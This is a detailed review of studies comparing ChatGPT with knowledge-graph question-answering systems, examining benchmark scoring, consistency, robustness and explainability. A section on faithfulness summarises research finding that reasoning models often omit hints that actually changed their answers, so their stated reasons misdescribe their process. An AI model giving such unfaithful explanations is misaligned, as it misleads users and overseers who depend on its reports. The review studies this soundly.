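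If ChatGPT answered a question correctly once, there was more than a one in four chance that another run would fail. KGQAn's answers never vary, so asking again doesn't fix a wrong one. The team rated determinism "high" for both systems, which seems inconsistent with ChatGPT's mixed results on a third of the QALD-9 questions.

### Which kinds of question each system could answer

The team sorted the questions by linguistic type. Each cell in this table gives the number of questions KGQAn answered, the number ChatGPT answered in the follow-up mode, and the number asked.

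| Type | QALD-9 | YAGO | DBLP | MAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 46 / 68 / 81 | 61 / 52 / 87 | 49 / 11 / 85 | 40 / 16 / 75 |
| One fact, type of answer named | 7 / 19 / 28 | 5 / 4 / 6 | 4 / 1 / 11 | 2 / 0 / 7 |
| Several facts | 9 / 27 / 37 | 2 / 2 / 6 | 1 / 1 / 4 | 9 / 4 / 16 |
| Yes or no | 0 / 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 / 1 | none asked | 2 / 0 / 2 |

On QALD-9, KGQAn answered 57% of the plain one-fact questions and 23% of the 69 more complex ones. ChatGPT's share fell much less, from 84% to 71%. The complex questions accounted for 33 of its 55-question lead. Omar, Mangukiya and colleagues took this as evidence that ChatGPT copes better with complex questions, which is a fair reading of the QALD-9 results. KGQAn has to find every relation in the question and match each one to the graph without error, while ChatGPT answers without these steps.

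ChatGPT's advantage did not carry over to the other benchmarks. They contain 53 questions that are not simple one-fact questions, of which KGQAn answered 25 and ChatGPT answered 13. On YAGO the two tied at 7 of 13. ChatGPT's handling of language may have helped it, but it also needed the facts, and it mostly lacked them for questions about papers and citations. If its training data included the QALD-9 test file, that would have inflated its score on the benchmark where it answered the most questions.

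The side test on LC-QuAD 2.0 covered the kinds of question that KGQAn could not represent. A two-part question might ask who Barack Obama's wife is and where he got married. A temporal question might ask whom he married in 1992, and a count question might ask how many siblings Edward III of England had. ChatGPT answered 90% of the two-part and temporal questions correctly. It answered 10% of the count questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the other half.

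Ten questions of each type are too few to give a precise rate, but a gap between 90% and 10% is too wide to be luck. The team's example of a temporal question is easier than it looks because Obama has married only once, so a system that ignored the date would give the same answer. A harder question would ask about someone who has married several times, so that the answer depends on the year.

ChatGPT had trouble with counting for the same reason it had trouble with long lists. To count Edward III's siblings from memory, it had either to have met the number in its training text or to recall every sibling and count them, and forgetting one would make the total wrong. A database engine can count easily once it has the right query, because SPARQL has a built-in count. But KGQAn's model of a question had no place for a count, so KGQAn could not interpret these requests. ChatGPT could interpret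 them but usually could not count correctly. Nobody ran KGQAn on these thirty questions, so they show only what ChatGPT could do with questions outside KGQAn's range.

### Was ChatGPT's correctness "low"?

On the academic graphs DBLP and MAG, ChatGPT answered 33 of the 200 questions with three attempts at each, and KGQAn answered 107. The team thinks ChatGPT's training data did not contain enough of what these graphs hold. This is plausible and fits ChatGPT's frequent non-answers on MAG. Few web pages state in prose which papers a researcher wrote or who cited them, so ChatGPT would have seen most such facts rarely or never.

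The verdict is hard to defend on general knowledge. Across QALD-9 and YAGO, ChatGPT answered 176 of 250 questions and KGQAn 130. The two would be about level even if ChatGPT got credit only for questions it answered correctly in all three runs. It did so on 83 QALD-9 questions and at least 44 YAGO questions, since the determinism figure means that at most 15 YAGO questions got mixed results, for a total of at least 127. ChatGPT's F1 of 65.56 on YAGO was also the highest that any system scored on any of the four benchmarks, and the study rates KGQAn "high" with F1 scores between 44 and 56. The team write in their discussion that both systems could answer a high percentage of the general knowledge questions, which fits the counts much better than their summary table does.

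One problem is that the table counts the same failing twice. ChatGPT also gets "low" in a separate row for generality across fields, because of its results on the academic graphs, DBLP and MAG. Without those graphs, the "low" for correctness rests only on incomplete lists on QALD-9. Incomplete lists are a serious fault when a program takes the answers as input, which is the use the team had in mind, but they hardly matter to someone who wants one fact.

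*Evaluating ChatGPT as a Question Answering System*, a review and test of the chatbot from December 2023, summarizes the February study. It credits ChatGPT with more robust and explainable conversations, and lists correctness among the remaining challenges, along with recent information and independence from any one field. The summary leaves out the 117 questions on QALD-9 and the lead on YAGO.

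## Human assessment of explanations, fluency and tolerance of errors

In the February 2023 study, ChatGPT did best on criteria that could not be scored automatically. Omar and colleagues ranked it first and their own system, KGQAn, second on robustness, explainability and question understanding, so bias towards their own system is not the obvious worry. As with the hand-scored correctness results, they do not say how many people did the judging or how often they agreed. For these three criteria they also give no rubric, so nobody else can tell what a reply had to contain to earn a "Yes".

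### Misspelled questions

ChatGPT solved 24 of the 25 faulty questions in the robustness test, a good result, but the test was very small. Even if the 25 questions had been unrelated, one failure would be compatible with a true success rate of about 80%, but they were variants of only five questions, all chosen because ChatGPT could answer them.

The test also lacked a baseline, which it needed because ChatGPT's answers varied from run to run even without misspellings. On the QALD-9 questions that ChatGPT got right at least once, 87% of its replies were correct. At that rate, 25 correctly spelled repeats would produce about three failures. One failure in 25 is therefore no evidence that the mistakes hurt ChatGPT, though the five questions were very easy and could have hidden a real effect. The larger test of March 2023 used automated spelling and paraphrase changes on many more questions.

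Omar and colleagues did not run the misspelled questions through KGQAn or EDGQA. They reasoned that a misspelled name would not match the name in the graph, and entered "No" for KGQAn. This is probably right for names, since KGQAn's text search for "Kaliningard" would most likely return nothing. A misspelling elsewhere in the question might matter less. KGQAn ranks relations using word vectors from a tool such as FastText, which builds them partly from fragments of words, so the vector for a misspelled "shore" could still be close to the right relation.

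Spell checking was also already common in entity linking tools by 2017, according to *Entity Linking for Queries by Searching Wikipedia Sentences*, which reports spelling mistakes in 6.9% of the queries in one test set and 23.0% in another. So ChatGPT's "Yes" is believable, though the evidence for it is thin. KGQAn's "No" is an untested prediction about one program, and its developers could have added a spell checker.

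### "Perfect" understanding

The team concluded that ChatGPT had "a perfect understanding of questions, even for those it fails to answer". Their example is a question about how many papers Du Linna published, which ChatGPT didn't answer. ChatGPT's advice on where to look shows that it recognised a person and a request about publications, but not that it recognised a request for a number, because the same reply would also suit "Which papers did Du Linna publish?"

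Omar and colleagues also contradict themselves on this point. When they define their "no answer" category, they say such failures happen mainly because ChatGPT had not seen the information in training or did not understand the entity in the question.

The comparison was also uneven. Raters could inspect the patterns that the graph QA systems produce, but when ChatGPT gave a wrong answer in good English, they could not tell from the reply alone whether it had misread the question or lacked a fact. Asking ChatGPT to restate each question as a list of entities and relations would have given the raters something comparable to inspect.

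The closing table's milder claim, that ChatGPT is "advanced" and KGQAn "basic" at understanding questions, is fair. A correct answer is decent evidence that a system understood the question, and in the side test ChatGPT answered nearly all the two-part and time-limited questions, which KGQAn could not represent.

### What readers prefer

Explainability is the hardest of the three judgements to interpret. Omar and colleagues define it as "the ability to provide explanations, or additional details related to the question", and add that explanations make users more confident. They do not report how many replies contained an explanation or whether the explanations were true.

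The definition conflates three properties of an answer. A fluent answer reads well, an explained answer comes with reasons or context, and a traceable answer shows the user which source or facts it came from. "Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel" is fluent. Adding that the two had left Fairchild Semiconductor in 1968 to do so explains it, but the answer is still not traceable because it doesn't show where the claim came from. A bare list of the two names would be traceable if it came with the triples that link Intel to its founders.

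*How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much ChatGPT's explanations and fluency appealed to readers. The team collected human and ChatGPT answers to about 24,000 English and 13,000 Chinese questions in a dataset called HC3. They then sampled about 30 questions from each part of the dataset and assigned two to five testers to each part. For each question, testers saw a human answer and a ChatGPT answer, imagined having asked the question, and chose the more helpful answer. They chose ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese.

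The English results by type of question, with average answer lengths for the whole collection, are as follows.

| Questions | Human answer (words) | ChatGPT answer (words) | ChatGPT more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 35 | 132 | 72% |
| Computer science terms | 229 | 208 | 71% |
| Finance | 202 | 226 | 60% |
| Reddit, "explain like I'm five" | 134 | 195 | 59% |
| Medicine | 93 | 210 | 23% |

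ChatGPT did best on the short factual questions, which are the closest to those in the graph benchmarks. But the human answers came from WikiQA, a set of questions paired with sentences from Wikipedia, so testers were comparing a paragraph with a sentence. Longer answers did not always do better. On medicine, ChatGPT wrote more than twice as much as the humans but did much worse than they did, including in Chinese (30%). Guo and colleagues suggest that people with a medical question wanted a straightforward answer.

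The testers were eight people whom the paper calls "experts" only because they used ChatGPT often. In a separate test with the same paired layout, they identified the ChatGPT answer 90% of the time in English, so they could usually tell whose answer they were choosing. Nobody asked them to check facts. Volunteers who later browsed the collection noticed that ChatGPT sometimes invented legal provisions, and that people cited laws, books and papers more often than ChatGPT did. HC3 is good evidence that readers liked ChatGPT's prose, but it includes no graph QA system and does not measure whether the preferred answers were right.

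### Do explanations help readers catch mistakes?

If an explanation is useful, it should help a reader accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow the subject matter but were unlikely to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. There were five groups of 25, and each saw a different kind of supporting text. The published precision and recall imply these acceptance rates:

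| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An explanation arguing for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their results are slightly more favorable to one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 5. The 5-point increase could be chance, since each group judged about 100 wrong answers. Still, people who read a one-sided explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers. That share fell below half only when people read arguments both for and against the answer.

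Sources seem to protect readers from wrong answers better than explanations do. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kim and co-workers on general knowledge questions, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Łajewska and Balog (2026) found in *Trust Me on This* that showing supporting passages raised readers' trust more than other kinds of explanation, but only on factual or technical questions, and that trust did not always follow the quality of the answer. Under the 2023 definition, which counts added confidence as a benefit, an explanation that made a wrong answer more convincing would score full marks.

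### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can be true and still misdescribe how the model got its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. Omar and colleagues did not test whether ChatGPT's explanations are faithful, but others have since developed ways to test this.

A common way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to one option, and check whether the explanation mentions the hint in cases where it changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the relevant cases, depending on the model. Earlier work with the same kinds of hint found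 rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

A keyword search found the acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answer texts. In 2023, ChatGPT users could see only the answer text.

Young's work also shows why the missing rater details matter. He applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and their faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with people, agreement between methods fell as low as a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If explicit written procedures can differ that much on one narrow yes-or-no question, reading the replies to 450 questions by an unspecified method cannot support a firm verdict.

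Readable reasoning can also mislead a careful reader about which parts mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each step in small models' solutions to maths problems. They had the model finish each solution 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and took the difference in how often it reached its original answer as the step's importance. In one geometry solution, two remarks about a possible error looked much alike, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged importance from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best performance possible given the noise in the measurements.

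The most reliable way to find out why a model gave an answer is to change the input. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code. The function `randomNum(max, min)`, called with 10 and 2, returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. With the parameters renamed `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, which showed that the names "max" and "min" had misled it.

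These studies used multiple-choice questions, maths and everyday chatbot requests, which involve some reasoning that a model can misreport. Recalling who founded Intel takes much less reasoning. For a recalled fact, the user mainly needs to know where it came from, and a model answering from memory cannot show that.

### Checking a query without any prose

A SPARQL query records exactly what a system asked the graph, so a user can check it even if the system explains nothing. An example comes from Jian, Dong and Özsu (2025), in *INTERACSPARQL*. They gave GPT-4o a question about a television show that starred Rowan Atkinson, had four seasons and started in 1983, and asked for a Wikidata query. The query returned nothing. Looking up its identifiers shows why:

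| Part of the question | Identifier in the query | What it means in Wikidata | Correct identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan Atkinson | Q7278 | political party | Q23760 |
| had four seasons | P1113 | number of episodes | P2437 |
| started in 1983 | P580 | start time | P580 |

The query asked for a show with a political party in its cast and four episodes in total. Anyone who can read the query and search Wikidata can find both errors in a minute and see what to replace. If a chatbot gave a wrong title from memory, the user could find out that it was wrong but not which step had failed. Identifiers also help readers catch mistakes in the surrounding text. Jian and colleagues swap the names of the two properties in one sentence of their paper, and readers can spot the mistake from the identifiers printed beside the names.

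The check requires some knowledge of SPARQL, and a correct query still returns a wrong answer if the graph contains a wrong fact. KGQAn runs many queries for one question, so the user would also need to see which of them produced the answer.

InteracSPARQL is meant to remove the need to read SPARQL. It splits a query into its parts, and fixed rules turn each part into a plain sentence, replacing identifiers with their names in the graph. A language model then smooths the wording. The sentences describe the query itself, so they can be traced back to it as long as the smoothing doesn't change their meaning.

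Jian and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 20 people with graduate-level training, without revealing which system had written which. The participants clearly preferred InteracSPARQL's explanations to those from a model that had received only the query and a request to explain it. Preferences were mixed when the other model also had worked examples to imitate. That model's explanations were attractive and clear, but participants, who could compare them with the query, noticed that they left out important details. The study collected ratings and preferences, so it does not show how often an explanation helps someone spot a faulty query.

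The explanations also feed an automatic loop in which a language model reads them, looks for errors and revises the query up to five times. On QALD-10, a Wikidata test set, the loop raised GPT-4o's macro-averaged F1 from 13.6% to 39.3%. Most of the gain came from search tools that look up identifiers. The score fell to 11.2% without these tools and to 35.1% without the explanations. The loop also stopped as soon as the query matched the gold standard, which real users do not have, so these scores are somewhat inflated.

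### Right answers without evidence

A query shows where an answer came from only if the system used the query's results to produce it. This is no longer safe to assume, because many newer systems are agents, language models that work in steps and call tools such as a graph search. An agent can search the graph and then answer from memory.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, separate three levels of success. An answer is correct if it matches the gold answer. It is reached if the graph returned the gold answer at some point in the search. It is supported if the retrieved triples are enough to establish it. To measure support, they compare the triples that the agent retrieved, T, with the gold supporting triples, S:

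coverage = |T ∩ S| / |S|

If an answer requires three triples and the agent retrieves two, coverage is 67%. The table gives results on GTSQA, a test set that includes its supporting triples. FoG-4B is the team's own agent.

| Agent | Correct | Reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-on-Graph, with GPT-4o-mini | 39.3% | 35.7% | 25.4% |
| Think-on-Graph, with GPT-4o-mini | 42.4% | 51.0% | 37.3% |
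| KG-R1, a trained 4-billion-parameter model | 47.7% | 61.4% | 54.1% |
| FoG-4B, the same size | 50.5% | 65.3% | 58.6% |

Plan-on-Graph answered correctly more often than the graph returned the right answer, so at least 9% of its right answers cannot have come from the graph. On WikiWebQuestions, an easier set, GPT-4o-mini got 68.1% of questions right with no graph, and adding Think-on-Graph raised this only to 72.8%. A high score on such a set is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent used its evidence.

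FoG-4B did better because its training rewarded it the first time it retrieved each supporting triple. Without that reward, coverage on GTSQA fell from 58.6% to 51.4%. Replacing the reward with a language model's score of the agent's reasoning gave a coverage of only 53.4%. Judging how plausible the reasoning looked worked less well than checking what the agent had retrieved, and the 2023 method also relies on plausibility. FoG-4B still missed about 41% of the supporting triples, though coverage may understate support because an agent that proved its answer by a different route would lose credit.

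### Which of the 2023 judgements hold up

The "Yes" for ChatGPT's robustness and the "advanced" for its question understanding are reasonable, but "perfect" understanding goes beyond the evidence. For explainability, the "Yes" for ChatGPT and the "No" for KGQAn accurately describe what users saw, since only ChatGPT explained its answers in prose. If explainability means traceability, however, KGQAn had the stronger claim. Omar and colleagues partly recognised this when they proposed that future systems show users the steps from question to query, so that someone who asked about a city could see that the system had looked up a country. KGQAn already produced those steps in 2023 but did not display them.

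## The larger test of March 2023

Omar and colleagues scored 450 questions by hand, so they could say little about particular kinds of question, and nothing about languages other than English. In *Can ChatGPT Replace Traditional KBQA Models?*, Tan, Min and colleagues (2023) automated the scoring and ran about 190,000 questions. ("KBQA models" is their name for graph QA systems.) The first version, from March 2023, covered ChatGPT and four older language models, and the final version, later that year, added GPT-4. All six models answered from memory, and OpenAI has long since replaced the five it made.

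For each dataset, the team compared the language models' scores with the best published score and did not run any graph QA systems itself. The comparison is reliable only where the published scores are comparable to the team's own measurements, and on several datasets they were a poor match.

### Eight datasets and six models

| Dataset | Questions | Number used |
|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | Multi-step questions, each with a program that spells out the reasoning | 106,173 |
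| LC-QuAD 2.0 | Complex questions over Wikidata and DBpedia | 26,975 |
| WebQSP | Real queries from Google's logs, mostly simple | 4,700 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | Multi-step questions built from those in WebQSP | 31,158 |
| GrailQA | Questions over Freebase that test unfamiliar combinations and subjects | 6,763 |
| GraphQuestions | A smaller Freebase set with few training questions | 4,776 |
| QALD-9 | Questions written by people, in 13 languages | 6,045 |
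| MKQA | General questions in 26 languages | 6,144 |

More than half of the questions come from KQA Pro, so any average over the whole collection mostly reflects that dataset.

The OpenAI models, from oldest to newest, were a version of GPT-3, two versions of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) and GPT-4. The test also included FLAN-T5, an open model from Google with 11 billion parameters, for contrast. None of the models was trained on the datasets, whereas the graph QA systems behind the published scores had mostly learned from thousands of questions with known answers or queries.

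The team also labelled every question by the type of its answer, such as a person, a date or a number, and by the reasoning it needs. Where a dataset had no such labels, the team used a small BERT model to predict the answer type and keywords in the SPARQL query to identify the type of reasoning.

### Scoring a paragraph without a human reader

Suppose ChatGPT answered the Baltic question with "The Danish Straits flow into the Baltic Sea, and Kaliningrad lies on its shore." The team's program would score this in four steps.

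1. A parser breaks the reply into a tree, and the program collects the noun phrases and verb phrases. These include "the Danish Straits", "the Baltic Sea" and "Kaliningrad".
2. The program looks up the gold answer in Wikidata and adds its other names in many languages, such as "Ostsee" for the Baltic.
3. If a phrase equals one of these names, the answer counts as correct.
4. If none does, a multilingual version of BERT turns the phrases and names into vectors, and the program finds the highest cosine similarity between any phrase and any name. A similarity of 0.78 or more counts as correct. The program skips this step for numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers.

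To choose the threshold, the team sampled 3,000 questions of the types that use the similarity step and checked all six models' answers by hand. The lowest similarity between a gold answer and one of its aliases was 0.38, so they tried values from 0.38 to 1 and kept the one with the fewest mistakes, 0.78. At that threshold the program's average error rate, counting both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, was 2.71%. With a threshold of 1, which is effectively exact matching, it wrongly rejected 3.89% of answers on average.

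An error of that size cannot explain gaps of ten points or more. The estimate is probably slightly low, because the team chose the threshold and measured the error on the same sample, and it does not count mistakes in the gold answers. It also leaves out numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers. For those, the program required the gold answer word for word, so it may have rejected a correct date in an unexpected format. The team reports no error rate for these types, and numbers and dates are among the types on which the models did worst.

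Step 4 takes the highest similarity, so one matching phrase is enough. A reply that named one of 40 Tom Cruise films would get full marks, though its F1 would be 5%. A reply that credited Intel's founding to Robert Noyce and Andy Grove would also pass, though Grove was not a founder. The team's scores therefore show only how often a reply contained at least one right answer. The micro-average in the February study is at the opposite extreme.

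### The scores

The table gives the scores, in percent, of the five models in the March version. For two datasets, the final version replaced the published score with a lower one.

| Dataset | Best published score | FLAN-T5 | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 v2 | GPT-3.5 v3 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 93.85 | 37.27 | 38.28 | 38.01 | 40.35 | 47.93 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 33.10 | 30.14 | 33.04 | 33.77 | 39.04 | 42.76 |
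| WebQSP | 73.10 | 59.87 | 67.68 | 72.34 | 79.60 | 83.70 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 72.20 | 46.69 | 51.77 | 53.96 | 57.54 | 64.02 |
| GrailQA | 76.31 | 29.02 | 27.58 | 30.50 | 35.43 | 46.77 |
| GraphQuestions | 41.30, later 31.80 | 32.27 | 38.32 | 40.85 | 47.95 | 53.10 |
| QALD-9 | 80.40, later 67.82 | 30.17 | 38.54 | 44.95 | 46.19 | 45.71 |
| MKQA | 46.00 | 20.17 | 26.97 | 30.14 | 39.05 | 44.30 |

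ChatGPT beat the published score on LC-QuAD 2.0, WebQSP and GraphQuestions. GPT-4 beat it on the same three datasets and on MKQA, where ChatGPT had fallen short by less than two points. Both models were far behind on KQA Pro, where ChatGPT trailed by 46 points, and on GrailQA, where it trailed by 30.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the language models had overtaken graph QA systems on older datasets but not on the latest ones. Age doesn't explain the results well, since MKQA, where GPT-4 won, came out in the same year as GrailQA. How familiar the facts are probably matters more. WebQSP consists of questions people typed into Google, and each of the five models in the table got its highest score there. GrailQA's questions cover Freebase, which holds 3 billion facts in more than 100 subject areas, and most of those facts rarely come up in ordinary text.

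*Don't Generate, Discriminate* (2022) introduced Pangu, a system that uses a language model with access to the graph to build a query piece by piece. At each step, a program lists only the extensions that exist in the graph, and the language model picks the most plausible. With Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, and ten training examples, Pangu had an F1 of 56.3% on GrailQA, ahead of ChatGPT's 46.77% from memory. On WebQSP, the same setup had an F1 of 45.9%, far below ChatGPT's 83.70%.

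### Different questions, different measures

Researchers normally train a graph QA system on one part of a dataset and score it on another, the test split. Tan and colleagues ran the language models on nearly everything they could collect, and the parts they used can be identified by size. KQA Pro has 94,376 training and 11,797 validation questions, which add up to the 106,173 they used. ComplexWebQuestions has 27,639 training and 3,519 development questions, which also add up to the number used. The team say they used GrailQA's test set, but the 6,763 questions they used match the size of its development set. On these three datasets, therefore, the language models and the graph QA systems answered different questions.

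This probably matters less than it sounds. The parts of a dataset resemble one another, and a model that answers from memory has no advantage on training questions it has never seen. But ChatGPT could have been trained on the public training questions, as with the QALD-9 file in February, and hidden test answers don't carry that risk. The team could have avoided the problem on WebQSP, GraphQuestions and QALD-9 by reporting results on the test questions separately.

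The published scores also measure different things. The 33.10 for LC-QuAD 2.0 belongs to *UNIQORN* (2021), a system that answers questions from a mixture of graph data and text. Wizwand's page of benchmark results, *Knowledge Graph Question Answering on LC-QuAD 2.0 Wikidata dump 20 April 2021*, lists the figure as precision at 1 on the test split, the share of questions for which the system's top answer was right. This measure is fairly close to the one the team used for ChatGPT but stricter, because the team's program searched ChatGPT's whole reply for a match. Other systems had reported F1 scores of 53 to 59 on LC-QuAD 2.0 questions by 2021, but perhaps under easier conditions, so ChatGPT's lead there is uncertain.

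Pangu, a system that appeared three months before the March version of ChatGPT, was clearly stronger on GraphQuestions. It reached an F1 of 62.2% on a slightly trimmed copy of the dataset, about nine points above ChatGPT, even though F1 penalises incomplete lists and the team's scoring of ChatGPT did not. If Pangu is the comparison, ChatGPT loses one of its three wins. On WebQSP Pangu's F1 was 79.6%, so ChatGPT still leads, but by about 4 points instead of 11. The more lenient scoring could account for a gap of that size.

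On QALD-9, by contrast, the team compared ChatGPT with a score that was too high. They credit the score to Purkayastha, Dana and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Graph Question Answering via SPARQL Silhouette Generation*. That system drafts a SPARQL query and then corrects its relations. In realistic use, its macro-averaged F1 on the 150 test questions was 36.2%. It reached 55.3% only when the researchers gave it the correct entities and relations. Its recall was then 42.1%, which together with the F1 implies a precision of about 80.4%. The 80.40 in the March version is therefore very probably the precision from that test. The 67.82 that replaced it does not appear among the system's results.

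ChatGPT's 45.71% on QALD-9 would have beaten the realistic figure, or the 43.0% that Purkayastha and colleagues list for gAnswer. Its score in English alone was much higher, at 66.49%, or 371 of the 558 questions in QALD-9's training set (408) and test set (150) combined. In February, another team had got similar results on the same dataset with a very different scoring method. Scoring by hand, it found that ChatGPT got 59% of the test questions right on its first reply and 78% in at least one of three replies.

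GPT-4's fourth win, on MKQA, was probably not over a knowledge graph system. The score it beat, 46.00, comes from the paper that introduced MKQA, a general question answering dataset that does not depend on a knowledge graph.

The published score of 76.31 on GrailQA understates the gap. It fits the dataset's usual headline measure, which is the share of questions for which a system writes a fully correct query. Pangu's best version got 75.4% of the queries right, while its answers had an F1 of 81.7%. The paper's final version also mistakenly lists a GrailQA score, 62.98, under WebQSP. That number matches the share of correct queries that an older system, RnG-KBQA, achieved on GrailQA questions from unfamiliar subject areas.

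After these corrections, ChatGPT keeps its lead only on WebQSP and perhaps LC-QuAD 2.0, and it takes the lead on QALD-9. It still trails by a wide margin on KQA Pro and GrailQA. Lenient scoring makes these deficits more convincing, because ChatGPT needed only one matching phrase to be marked correct and still failed on more than half of the questions.

A test of both kinds of system on the same questions would have been more informative. DeepPavlov's *Can ChatGPT beat Knowledge Bases in Question Answering?*, a blog post by the makers of an open-source language toolkit, describes a very small one. The author put 50 questions from LC-QuAD 1.0 to ChatGPT and to DeepPavlov's own graph QA system, which answered 54% correctly. ChatGPT did worse. The conditions favored ChatGPT, because the author checked its replies by hand, dropped questions with more than five gold answers, and sometimes reworded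 a question when the reply was of the wrong type. But the graph system was the author's own product, with a version made for this dataset, and a score from 50 questions can easily be off by ten points.

### Numbers, dates and languages

ChatGPT's accuracy depended heavily on the type of answer. It was right on 64% of questions about places and 61% of those about organisations, but on only 37% of questions about dates and 31% of questions with a numerical answer. The older models scored lower on numerical questions, at 16% to 21%, but one version of GPT-3.5 beat ChatGPT on dates, with 43%.

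Of the kinds of reasoning tested, ChatGPT was weakest at counting (28% correct), which is consistent with its results on the ten count questions in the February study. It did far better on questions that required comparing two things (75%) or combining sets (70%). It correctly answered 45% of multi-hop questions and 47% of "star-shaped" questions, which give several facts about one unknown, as the Baltic question does. One of the GPT-3.5 versions did slightly better on both types.

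The team also tested ChatGPT on questions that carry just one reasoning label. The idea comes from CheckList, a method for testing language software that borrows from software engineering, where a minimum functionality test checks a single basic ability. Although one would expect these questions to be easier, accuracy fell from 75% to 31% on comparisons and from 63% to 51% on filtering. It rose by about three points on multi-hop and star-shaped questions. These changes probably occurred because the selection changed which questions were in each group, though in the March version the team took them as a sign that ChatGPT handles combined reasoning better than single operations. One comparison question, for example, is hard because of the facts it needs, since it asks which of two films had the shorter running time, given where each was released or shot.

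The multilingual results come from QALD-9, where the same questions exist in different languages. ChatGPT scored highest in every language.

| Language | ChatGPT | Language | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.49 | Portuguese | 52.64 |
| Dutch | 65.05 | Brazilian Portuguese | 50.00 |
| German | 62.54 | Chinese | 33.46 |
| French | 62.19 | Russian | 32.24 |
| Spanish | 61.87 | Persian | 22.03 |
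| Romanian | 59.55 | Hindi | 21.48 |
| Italian | 58.96 | | |

The low score in Chinese puzzled the team, who wondered whether the training text was too scarce or too poor. The script may also matter. ChatGPT scored 50% or more in all nine languages that use the Latin alphabet and below 34% in the other four. It scored nearly twice as high in Romanian and Dutch as in Russian, which has far more text on the web. Part of the gap could come from the scoring, which depends on the parser splitting the reply correctly and on Wikidata having the name in the right script. The team reports no scoring error rate by language, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap reflects ChatGPT's knowledge.

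### What prompting changed

Tan and colleagues tried three ways of changing the input to see whether ChatGPT responded as a person would expect. In CheckList's terms, this is a directional expectation test.

The simplest method was to tell ChatGPT what type of answer the question needed. Scores rose by about 7 points for numbers, 7 for miscellaneous answers and 4 for yes-or-no questions, and fell for people, places, organisations, dates and reasons. Most of these changes are too small to be meaningful. The smallest samples that fit the percentages range from 14 to 118 questions for each type, and at those sizes the gain on numbers is one question and the loss on dates is three. Over all types, the total rises from 294 to 296 correct out of 439. In DeepPavlov's test, naming the answer type likewise helped with some numerical questions and made little difference elsewhere.

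Another test gave ChatGPT a question with its SPARQL query, then changed the reasoning the question required, for example by altering a condition, and asked for the new query. A person checked the results. Out of 20 questions for each kind of reasoning, ChatGPT got 3 wrong on filtering, 5 on set operations, 6 on counting and 7 on comparison. Overall, it failed about a quarter of the time, even though it had the correct query for the original question.

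The third change had the largest effect. The team first asked ChatGPT about the key nouns in a question, so that the relevant facts were already in the conversation when they asked the question itself. They modelled this on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The table compares accuracy with and without the preliminary questions.

| Type of question | Asked directly | After preliminary questions | Change |
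|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 27.52 | 63.30 | +35.78 |
| Numerical answer | 23.64 | 54.26 | +30.62 |
| Filtering | 69.50 | 78.97 | +9.47 |
| Set operation | 83.51 | 91.33 | +7.82 |
| Comparison | 86.00 | 86.45 | +0.45 |
| Star-shaped | 43.44 | 42.03 | −1.41 |
| Multi-hop | 43.11 | 41.64 | −1.47 |
| Date | 31.57 | 30.07 | −1.50 |
| Person | 53.33 | 48.67 | −4.66 |

The gain on counting questions is far too large to be due to chance. The percentages fit a sample of 109 questions, of which ChatGPT got 30 right when asked directly and 69 after the preliminary questions. Once the relevant facts were in the conversation, ChatGPT could count them. It could probably already produce many of the items but failed to put them together when asked directly.

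The same trick did not help with multi-hop questions. If ChatGPT didn't know one of the facts needed for the answer, or had it wrong, talking about the nouns in the question would not supply it. A preliminary question about the first entity also doesn't necessarily bring up the second, which the original question doesn't name. The team did not try asking about each hop in turn, which might have worked better.

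### Stability under misspelling and paraphrase

Tan and colleagues generated question variants automatically, whereas Omar and colleagues had made their 25 faulty questions by hand. In what CheckList calls an invariance test, Tan and colleagues gave ChatGPT each original question, a version with random spelling errors and a paraphrase. They called the result stable if all three replies were right or all three were wrong. They ran the test on two samples, one sorted by answer type and one by reasoning type, and checked the judgements by hand.

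| Original, misspelled, paraphrased | Answer-type sample | Reasoning-type sample |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 588 | 1,447 |
| All three wrong | 545 | 1,054 |
| Mixed | 300 | 647 |
| Stable | 79.06% | 79.44% |

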